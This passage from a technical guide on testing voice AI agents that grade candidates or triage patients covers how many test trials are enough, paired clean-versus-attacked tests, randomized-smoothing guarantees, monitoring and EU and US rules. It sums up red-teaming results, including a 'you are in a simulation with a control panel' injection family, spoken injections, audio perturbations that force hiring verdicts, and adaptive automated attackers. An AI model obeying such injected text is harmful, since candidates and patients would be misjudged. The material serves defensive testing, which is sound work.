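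The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded against even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that attackers were not running out of ideas.

The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

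One family of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An operator that finds one successful attack should therefore try close variants of it on other questions before treating the fault as isolated.

The participants had advantages that a real attacker often lacks, since they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. But they could insert only one piece of text per attempt and could not build up pressure over several turns. The competition did not include voice agents, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

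### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent resists all 300 attacks in a test. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

So the true rate in that test could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. When *Aegis* limited its agents to narrow database queries, the success rate of attacks on authentication fell to 0% for all seven models. Each model faced about 50 such attempts, so the true rate for any single model could still be nearly 6%.

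Trials that share a recording are not independent. If the tester plays ten attacks on each of 30 recordings, and results for the same recording have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent trials by the formula used earlier for panels of judges. The upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. Adding speakers and recordings is usually more useful than making more attempts on the same ones.

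For other results, the Wilson interval gives a reliable range even with a small sample. If p̂ is the observed rate in n trials, the 95% interval is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The forced hiring verdict on Qwen2.5-Omni worked on 21 of 25 English recordings, or 84%, which gives a range of roughly 65% to 94%.

The more familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. When every attack fails, it gives a range of zero to zero, as though the agent were certainly secure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests instead. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals based on 15 observations contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for intervals from the basic bootstrap, a popular method that resamples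 the data.

Scoring clean and attacked versions of the same recordings measures the average score shift more precisely than scoring the same number of recordings from different people. Suppose scores vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 4 points, but the difference between the clean and attacked versions of a recording has a standard deviation of only 2. With 100 pairs, the 95% range for the average shift is about ±0.4 points. Comparing 100 clean recordings with 100 attacked recordings of other people would give about ±1.1 points.

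The tester also has to convert a rate per attempt into a rate per attacker. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 33% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰). An attacker who learns from failure can do much better. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 1.0% of attempts in the competition, which would imply about 10% over ten independent attempts. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that stores strategies learned from other models. With ten attempts per scenario, it succeeded against the same model in 9 of 21 scenarios from the competition, or 43%. The sample is small, with a Wilson range of about 24% to 64%, but even the bottom of that range is more than twice the figure for independent attempts.

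### What the voice test suites leave out

Several ready-made suites test voice agents, but none of them measures whether an assessed person can change a score or priority level.

*Aegis* comes closest to a realistic attack because its simulated caller adapts over as many as ten turns. Its scenarios cover banking, IT support and logistics. A language model judges success from a transcript, so it could miss an attack that depends on tone or a background voice.

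To study second voices, Liu and colleagues built AudioAgentSecurity, which contains 2,160 attack recordings. They gave each agent the user's request first without the attack and then with it, and compared the agent's actions. Someone testing an agent that assesses people can copy this design, but would need new recordings that try to change a score.

Other suites test whether spoken requests can make a model produce harmful content. Feng and colleagues describe two, JALMBench and AJailBench, that turn collections of written jailbreaks into speech. *τ-Voice*, *DuplexWorld* and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* test everyday performance in realistic conversation without an attacker, but they can still supply background noise, interruptions and hesitations for the honest recordings.

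### Conversations of several turns

Some attacks work only through repeated pressure, so a tester can't rely on single answers. In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), researchers at Cisco tested leading closed models with single messages and with whole conversations. The two methods ranked the models in different orders and exposed different failures.

The order of information can affect triage even without an attacker. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested triage on 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by clinicians. The models gave too much weight to the patient's first complaint and made poor use of later evidence. A tester should therefore present the same symptoms in different orders, and should especially include a caller who first asks about an appointment and mentions chest pain a minute later.

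In a live conversation, the tester can't keep everything except the manipulation identical, because each question depends on the previous answer. One solution is to simulate the speaker with a language model that answers from a sheet of fixed facts and a speech generator that reads the answers aloud. The tester runs each fact sheet perhaps 20 times with an honest speaker and 20 times with one who applies pressure, then compares the average scores and the questions the agent asked.

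The tester has to check that the simulated speaker kept to the facts it was given. If a simulated patient mentions a fever that wasn't among them, the agent may be right to assign a higher priority. The tester should also repeat a sample of the conversations with human callers, because simulated speakers may pause, interrupt and hesitate differently from people.

### Testing a vendor's closed system

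A paired test requires only calls and their results, so a customer can run one even though it usually can't inspect the vendor's model, instructions or defences. *AUTOPI* attacks closed text agents in much the same way, by sending inputs and observing what they do.

The contract should permit test attacks and require the vendor to provide a test account with the same models, rubric and call path as the live service. For each test call, the customer needs the received audio, the transcript, the separate grader scores and the model version. The vendor is better placed to test adversarial perturbations because it has access to the weights or at least knows which components are public. It should share both the attacks that worked and the average success rate.

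A customer that can make only a few attempts should start with attacks that have beaten difficult targets. In Dziemian and colleagues' follow-up tests, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But even if 50 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, so a customer that can run only a few tests should limit what the agent can decide.

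### Retesting after an update

A small change to an LLM grader's prompt can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) added a short instruction to be a strict grader and tested it on exams from 570 students, marked out of 35. With this instruction, 14 of 17 open models had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of those models stopped grading altogether. On a second exam, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better, so an operator can't assume that a change that is safe for one exam is safe for another.

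Security fixes can also create new weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which developers trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates. After the training, an unfamiliar kind of attack succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. They also cite a report from Anthropic that early versions of a model trained to recognise injections in the output of software tools became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted.

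The operator should therefore repeat the paired test after any change to the model, instructions, rubric, recogniser or calling software. It should keep part of the test set secret from the developers so that they can't tune the agent to it. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until the operator has finished testing.

Testers need to run each old attack several times after an update. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time, so three failures are weak evidence that the developers have fixed the problem.

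### Monitoring in daily use

A test before launch can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Aegis* recommends detailed logs and a system that monitors conversations and passes risky ones to a person. For an assessment agent, warning signs include a sudden rise in scores just above the pass mark, the same odd phrase in several candidates' answers, and audible speech with an empty transcript. None of these proves an attack. For example, a popular preparation course could also spread a phrase.

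On a triage line, the random checks described earlier should cover calls the agent sent to the routine queue, because an urgent caller there may never complain. If 1% of those calls are urgent, a weekly sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and four weekly samples together have a 98% chance.

*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) recommends regular audits that compare the AI's triage with what later happened to the patients. It also recommends flagging anyone who has waited longer than a limit set for their condition, so that staff can reassess them. Flagging long waits can catch an urgent patient whom the AI triaged wrongly, whatever caused the mistake.

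The operator can also place known test calls in the live service each week, marked so that staff can remove them before they delay a patient. If a test call that used to reach a nurse no longer does, something has changed, even if the vendor has not announced an update.

### A test plan for a triage line

A triage test has to measure the rates of both missed cases and unnecessary care, because a buyer who compares only one of them could easily choose the wrong system. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests models that advise patients, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of missed urgent cases when prompted, at 9.8%, but its unnecessary-care rate was 56.9%. Gemini Pro's unnecessary-care rate was 14.6%, but it missed 63.7% of cases that needed professional care.

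A model's confidence can't replace testing. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent than it was, and the chatbot's confidence was high in every case.

The plan below is for an invented phone line that sends callers to a nurse or to a routine queue. Callers who report a symptom on a fixed list should always go to the nurse. Clinicians write the test cases, and at least 100 people record them. The test uses a separate phone number with the same software, so it doesn't delay real patients. The limits are examples, and clinical staff should set their own before testing begins.

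| Test | Calls | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent callers with a listed symptom, no attack | 300, each run twice | Any caller goes to the routine queue |
| Urgent callers without a listed symptom, no attack | 300, each run twice | The agent misses clearly more than experienced nurses do on the same recordings |
| The caller or a relative plays down the symptoms, or falsely says that a nurse has already assessed them | Attacked versions of all 600 | Any caller with a listed symptom goes to the routine queue, or at least 6 more of the others do than in the clean runs |
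| Bad line, second voice or a sound that garbles a word | Altered versions of the 300 calls with a listed symptom | The agent loses a listed symptom and neither asks again nor transfers the call |
| Adaptive attack by ten testers who know the defences | 20 calls each | Any method keeps a caller with a listed symptom from the nurse in two of five repeats |
| Routine callers, some of whom exaggerate | 300 | Transfers exceed what the nurses can answer within a safe waiting time |
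| Callers with strong accents, speech devices or an interpreter | At least 60 urgent calls per group | Any group has a clearly higher miss rate, or the agent ends a call because a voice sounds synthetic |

The first row allows no failures because even zero failures in 300 independent calls would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, and a single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because some speakers record several cases, so the calls are not fully independent. Sixty calls per group can rule out only a miss rate above about 5%, so the operator should keep collecting data on each group after launch.

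If the line passes, nurses should listen to every call sent to the routine queue for the first few weeks, and then to random samples. The clinic should send all callers straight to nurses again if staff find a listed symptom in a routine call, if an update goes live without a retest, or if the recordings needed for these checks are missing. The clinic therefore needs enough nurses on call to run the line without the agent.

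## Proofs, standards and legal duties

A proof can cover every attack of a defined kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas a test covers only the attacks that someone tried. Such proofs exist for altered audio, but only for changes far quieter than the ones attackers use. Laws and standards mostly call for documents and tests instead of proofs.

### A guarantee against small changes

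Randomised smoothing can give a provable guarantee to any model that picks from a fixed set of outcomes, such as "pass" and "fail". The operator makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and takes the commonest outcome. No perturbation smaller than R can change that outcome, where

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise added to each sample, on a scale where full volume is 1. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common outcome, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a perturbation d is now √(Σdᵢ²), which depends on all its samples, not just the largest.

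The guarantee works because the noise blurs the difference between the original and the altered recording. At worst, a perturbation d of size ‖d‖ lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖d‖/s) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖d‖/s). These become equal when ‖d‖ = R, so the winner stays ahead for any smaller perturbation. The argument assumes nothing about the model or how the attacker found d, so it holds even against an attacker with white-box access.

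Suppose s = 0.02, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then R = 0.01 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.026. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contains 160,000 samples. If the speech has a typical level of 0.05, its size is 0.05 × √160,000 = 20. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations that are at least

20 log₁₀(20 ÷ 0.026) ≈ 58 decibels

below the speech. AudioHijack's perturbations were 29 decibels below it, which makes them about 28 times as large as R. The forced hiring verdicts of Roh and colleagues needed changes only about 7 decibels below the speech, more than 300 times as large as R.

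More noise would increase R, but covering an attack at 29 decibels with the same probabilities would take noise at 11 times the level of the speech, which would drown out the answer. A more confident model, with pA raised to 0.999 and pB lowered to 0.001, would only move the limit from 58 to 50 decibels. Long answers are harder to protect because the size of the speech grows with its length while R does not, so the limit for a 100-second answer would be 68 decibels.

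The operator also has to estimate pA by running the model many times. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same outcome, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.993, which caps R at about 2.5 times s. An interview with 20 answers would need 20,000 runs, which is feasible for a grader running overnight but not for a live interviewer.

### Smoothing applied to speech

A speech recogniser has too many possible transcripts for a simple vote to choose between them reliably. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore combined 16 transcripts by keeping the most common word at each position. They also gave the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, extra training on noisy speech.

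With noise of s = 0.02, the word error rate on unaltered recordings was 12%, compared with 9.7% for the original system. To force a sentence of their choice into the transcript, attackers who knew about the defence needed a perturbation only 8 decibels quieter than the speech, compared with 27 decibels quieter without the defence. The attack still worked, but a recruiter who played the recording would hear the perturbation. This result comes from a test, not from the proof.

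Olivier and Raj proved a weaker guarantee. If a noisy transcript stays below a given word error rate more than half the time, by a known margin, it still does so more than half the time after any perturbation smaller than R. The guarantee does not protect particular words, so a 10% limit allows two wrong words in a 30-word answer, and one of them could be the "no" in "no chest pain". Computing the guarantee also takes thousands of runs, which they considered an open problem for large recognisers.

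Classifying single words is easier. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) applied randomized smoothing to a model that sorts one-second clips into 12 classes of spoken command. At their strongest noise setting, the model classified 92.1% of clips correctly with some guarantee that small changes to the audio would not alter the result, but the median guarantee covered only changes about 66 decibels quieter than the speech.

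The radius R is hard to interpret without knowing the recording's energy. The same radius of 0.008 corresponded to 84 decibels for the spoken commands and 91 for a set of environmental sounds, because the recordings had different energies. If the operator adds the noise to a spectrogram instead of the waveform, the guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram. If software clips the noisy audio before the model receives it, the guarantee applies to the model and the clipping together. In a voice call, the codec and noise suppression usually come before the smoothing, so the guarantee covers changes in the audio that reaches the smoothing step, not the changes a candidate makes on her laptop.

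*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, the newest defence for agents that listen while they talk, adds noise during training to both the audio and the numbers into which the agent's codec converts it. Attackers with white-box access who kept their changes below the estimated threshold of hearing forced a chosen reply in 91.7% of attempts on the undefended agent and 8.3% after the training. The share of attempts that silenced the agent fell from 88.4% to 11.2%.

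Those figures are also test results. The provable version runs 1,000 noisy copies for each decision. At the radius reported, it guaranteed 47% of decisions, and the guarantee extends only to changes roughly 26 decibels below the threshold of hearing, "covering none of the demonstrated attacks". The 26-decibel figure is an estimate because the proof applies to the codec's numbers, and the conversion back to sound is approximate. A "decision" here means only which of nine kinds of reply the agent gives, so two replies of the same kind could still tell a caller different things.

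### Why no such bound covers plain speech

A three-second spoken injection at normal volume has a size of about 11 (0.05 × √48,000), more than 400 times the R in the worked example.

A much larger radius would not solve the problem. The word "no", spoken for half a second, has a size of about 4.5, so a guarantee that covered the injection would also force the grader to reach the same verdict whether or not a patient said "no". A grader has to respond to words, so no useful bound on the sound can protect it from injected words.

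Synthetic voices are even further away. Two unrelated ten-second recordings at the same level are about 28 apart, more than 1,000 times R. When an AI stand-in composes the answer itself, there is also no genuine recording to measure from.

An operator can, however, prove how the software handles a model's output, and these simple proofs are the most useful ones a vendor can offer. Under the triage rule described earlier, for example, the model can only add urgency. With four urgency levels, there are only 16 combinations of the rules' level and the model's, so an engineer can check every one. The engineer can check a cap on the points for each exam answer in the same way. These proofs hold against spoken injection, altered audio and attacks nobody has thought of, provided the attack doesn't also corrupt the input to the rule.

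### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including many assessment agents. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* quotes the entry for hiring, which includes systems used "to evaluate candidates". The Act also lists systems that evaluate what students have learned, detect cheating in tests or triage emergency patients. A tool that detects synthetic voices in an oral exam may therefore be a high-risk system itself. It is less clear whether a clinic's ordinary phone line counts as emergency triage.

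These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original general date was August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Vendors often replace their language models, and it is unclear when a new model counts as a significant design change. A buyer who wants these protections sooner can write them into the contract.

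Under the EU AI Act, the provider, usually the vendor, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make the system log its activity and design it so that people can oversee it. *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, calls for an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which must cover robustness, cybersecurity and their limits as well, according to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024). An employer or university that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it and must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

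Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring and education systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to test the systems. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's definition of robustness insufficiently specified, so a vendor cannot yet cite an official threshold that an agent must meet. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests checking for stress tests, adversarial testing by people, and monitoring for changes in the data.

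A product that complies with another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, can also count as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only for the requirements that its declaration of conformity covers. A buyer should ask whether that declaration covers manipulated speech or only ordinary software security.

Many vendors build on another company's model and can't inspect it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* points out that the vendor is still responsible for the finished system, although it may lack the technical information needed to show compliance. A vendor asked about security therefore can't just say that its model supplier handles it.

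**Does the candidate count as an attacker?** Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. A housemate who interferes with an interview clearly fits this description. A candidate may not, because she has permission to take the interview and is arguably not a third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the duty more broadly, as covering attempts by "users or third parties" to get around a system's safeguards.

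The broader reading seems better. The candidate's permission to answer questions does not extend to changing how the grader works, and the passage on manipulated inputs applies regardless of who supplied them. The Act's separate duty to manage risks also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a candidate trying to raise her score is easy to foresee. But no court appears to have settled the question, so the contract should name the assessed person as a possible attacker.

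The Act already bans AI that infers emotions from people's voices or faces in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. An interview grader that scores enthusiasm from tone of voice may therefore be illegal in the EU, whether or not anyone can fool it. The Act also requires providers of voice generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and the grace period for older generators ended on December 2, 2026. A mark could help identify a stand-in, but a codec may damage it, and people can use software that adds none. An honest user's speech device may also add one.

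### American rules on hiring

US rules on AI in hiring mainly protect applicants from discrimination and secrecy. None of the rules below sets a test for manipulation by applicants.

| Rule | What the employer must do | What evidence counts |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Get an independent bias audit each year and notify candidates | A published summary comparing outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity |
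| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020 | Explain the AI, get consent, and delete a video interview within 30 days if the applicant asks | Records of notices, consent and deletion |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Avoid AI use that has a discriminatory effect, and give notice when AI is used | Notices, with no single required test |
| California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025 | Avoid discrimination by automated systems and keep records for four years | Testing for bias can support the employer's defence |

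Vendors often advertise the audit required by New York City's rule. The audit compares how often candidates from different groups succeed. If a few candidates from every group manipulated the agent, those rates would barely change, so a clean audit is almost no evidence that the agent is secure.

Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 and in 2025 postponed the date it takes effect. Legislators have continued to revise the law, so employers there should check the current text.

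These rules still affect which defences an employer can use. A detector that flags people with speech devices could discriminate against disabled applicants. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, which could affect checks that compare speakers. An applicant who cheated in a video interview could ask the employer to delete the recording. An employer that needs recordings for appeals should plan its reviews around the deletion deadline and get legal advice before the first request arrives.

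### When triage software is a medical device

Whether triage software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. An agent that only books appointments is usually administrative software, while one that decides how urgently a patient needs care probably has a medical purpose. Agents that take details and filter out "non-clinical" calls fall between the two, because they may judge symptoms in practice even if the vendor describes them as receptionists.

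US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if its recommendations go to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them. An agent that tells a patient to wait until Monday doesn't qualify. The maker of an internet-connected device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's review must submit a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of software components. The agency's guidance also asks for a threat model and security testing, including attempts to break in.

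In the EU, an outside body generally has to review software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and the vendor needs clinical evidence as well as security documentation. Under the amending regulation, a system covered by both the device rules and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses follows the device rules' assessment procedure. It is less clear which of the two application dates governs such a system, so a vendor would be wise to prepare for 2027.

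ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing medical device risks, covers foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. This makes it more useful for dealing with patients who exaggerate or minimise their symptoms than device cybersecurity rules, which concentrate on intruders and software flaws. A clinic should ask to see an entry for "patient plays down symptoms" in the device's risk file, together with the test results.

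### NIST's taxonomy and the spoofing standards

The American standards agency NIST published a taxonomy called *Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2025. It gives vendors and testers common names for attacks and describes possible defences. It is voluntary and has no pass mark or certification, so a vendor that claims to be "NIST compliant" because of it should explain what steps it took.

In NIST's taxonomy, an adversarial perturbation is an evasion attack. Spoken injection is harder to classify. NIST calls an attack direct when the user gives the model hostile instructions, and indirect when the instructions arrive in material the model processes. A candidate who speaks such an instruction to the interviewer is making a direct attack, but when the same sentence reaches the grader in a transcript, it looks more like an indirect one. A vendor that has tested only one kind has therefore left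 either the interviewer or the grader untested. An AI stand-in that gives ordinary answers doesn't fit either kind.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard for testing whether a system detects spoofed voices. It covers impostors' attempts to deceive a biometric system, but not what they say in an exam. It requires separate error rates for fakes that the system accepts and real people it rejects. Testers must also report results separately for each type of attack, so good results on replayed recordings can't obscure failures to detect cloned voices, as they could in an average.

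ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not set maximum error rates, so a buyer who is told that a laboratory tested a product "to ISO/IEC 30107-3" knows the method but still needs the results. The standard covers fakes presented to a microphone, but not a synthetic voice that a candidate feeds straight into a call as a digital signal. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers such attacks on biometric systems, but it was written mainly for remote identity checks using faces.

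An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is even less direct evidence. It confirms that an organisation has a system for managing AI, but not that its agent resisted any particular attack.

### The evidence file

A buyer or auditor should ask for the following documents, all of them for the version in use.

| Document | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Purpose and legal status | What the agent decides, and whether the vendor treats it as high-risk or as a medical device, with reasons |
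| List of parts | Every model, speech recogniser, audio encoder and codec, with versions and a note of which are public |
| Threat model | The assessed person, bystanders and insiders as possible attackers, with the date of the last review |
| Paired tests | Clean and attacked results through the full call path, with sample sizes, ranges and the pass mark |
| Adaptive tests | What the attackers knew, how many attempts they had, and the attacks that worked |
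| Effects on honest people | False alarms and changed scores by accent, speech device and speech condition |
| Spoofing tests | Both error rates for each type of fake, including audio fed directly into the call |
| Guarantees | For smoothing, the noise level, where the noise enters and the limit in decibels below the speech. For code, the rule and the proof that it holds |
| Human review | What reviewers hear or read, how they choose random samples, and the outcomes of appeals |
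| Records | Retention periods, deletion rules and who can open the recordings |
| Updates and incidents | Every change since the last test, the retest results and known failures |

These documents are easier to judge when each supports a definite claim. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* sets out claims and their evidence as a structured argument. For a triage line, the main claim might be that no manipulation of the model can send a caller with a listed symptom to the routine queue. The evidence would be the rule in code, its proof and the test calls. The argument also has to include the assumption that speech recognition caught the symptom, and that assumption needs its own tests.

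The paired and adaptive test results deserve the most attention because they come closest to measuring manipulation of a real decision. A vendor may reasonably keep its working attacks confidential, but it can show them to an auditor or let buyers run their own tests. If it refuses both, buyers have no independent evidence that the agent is secure.

An auditor can check the file by picking a completed session at random and asking the vendor to reconstruct it. The vendor should be able to show how the stored audio led to the final result and name whoever approved it. A vendor that can't do this probably can't investigate a suspicious session either.
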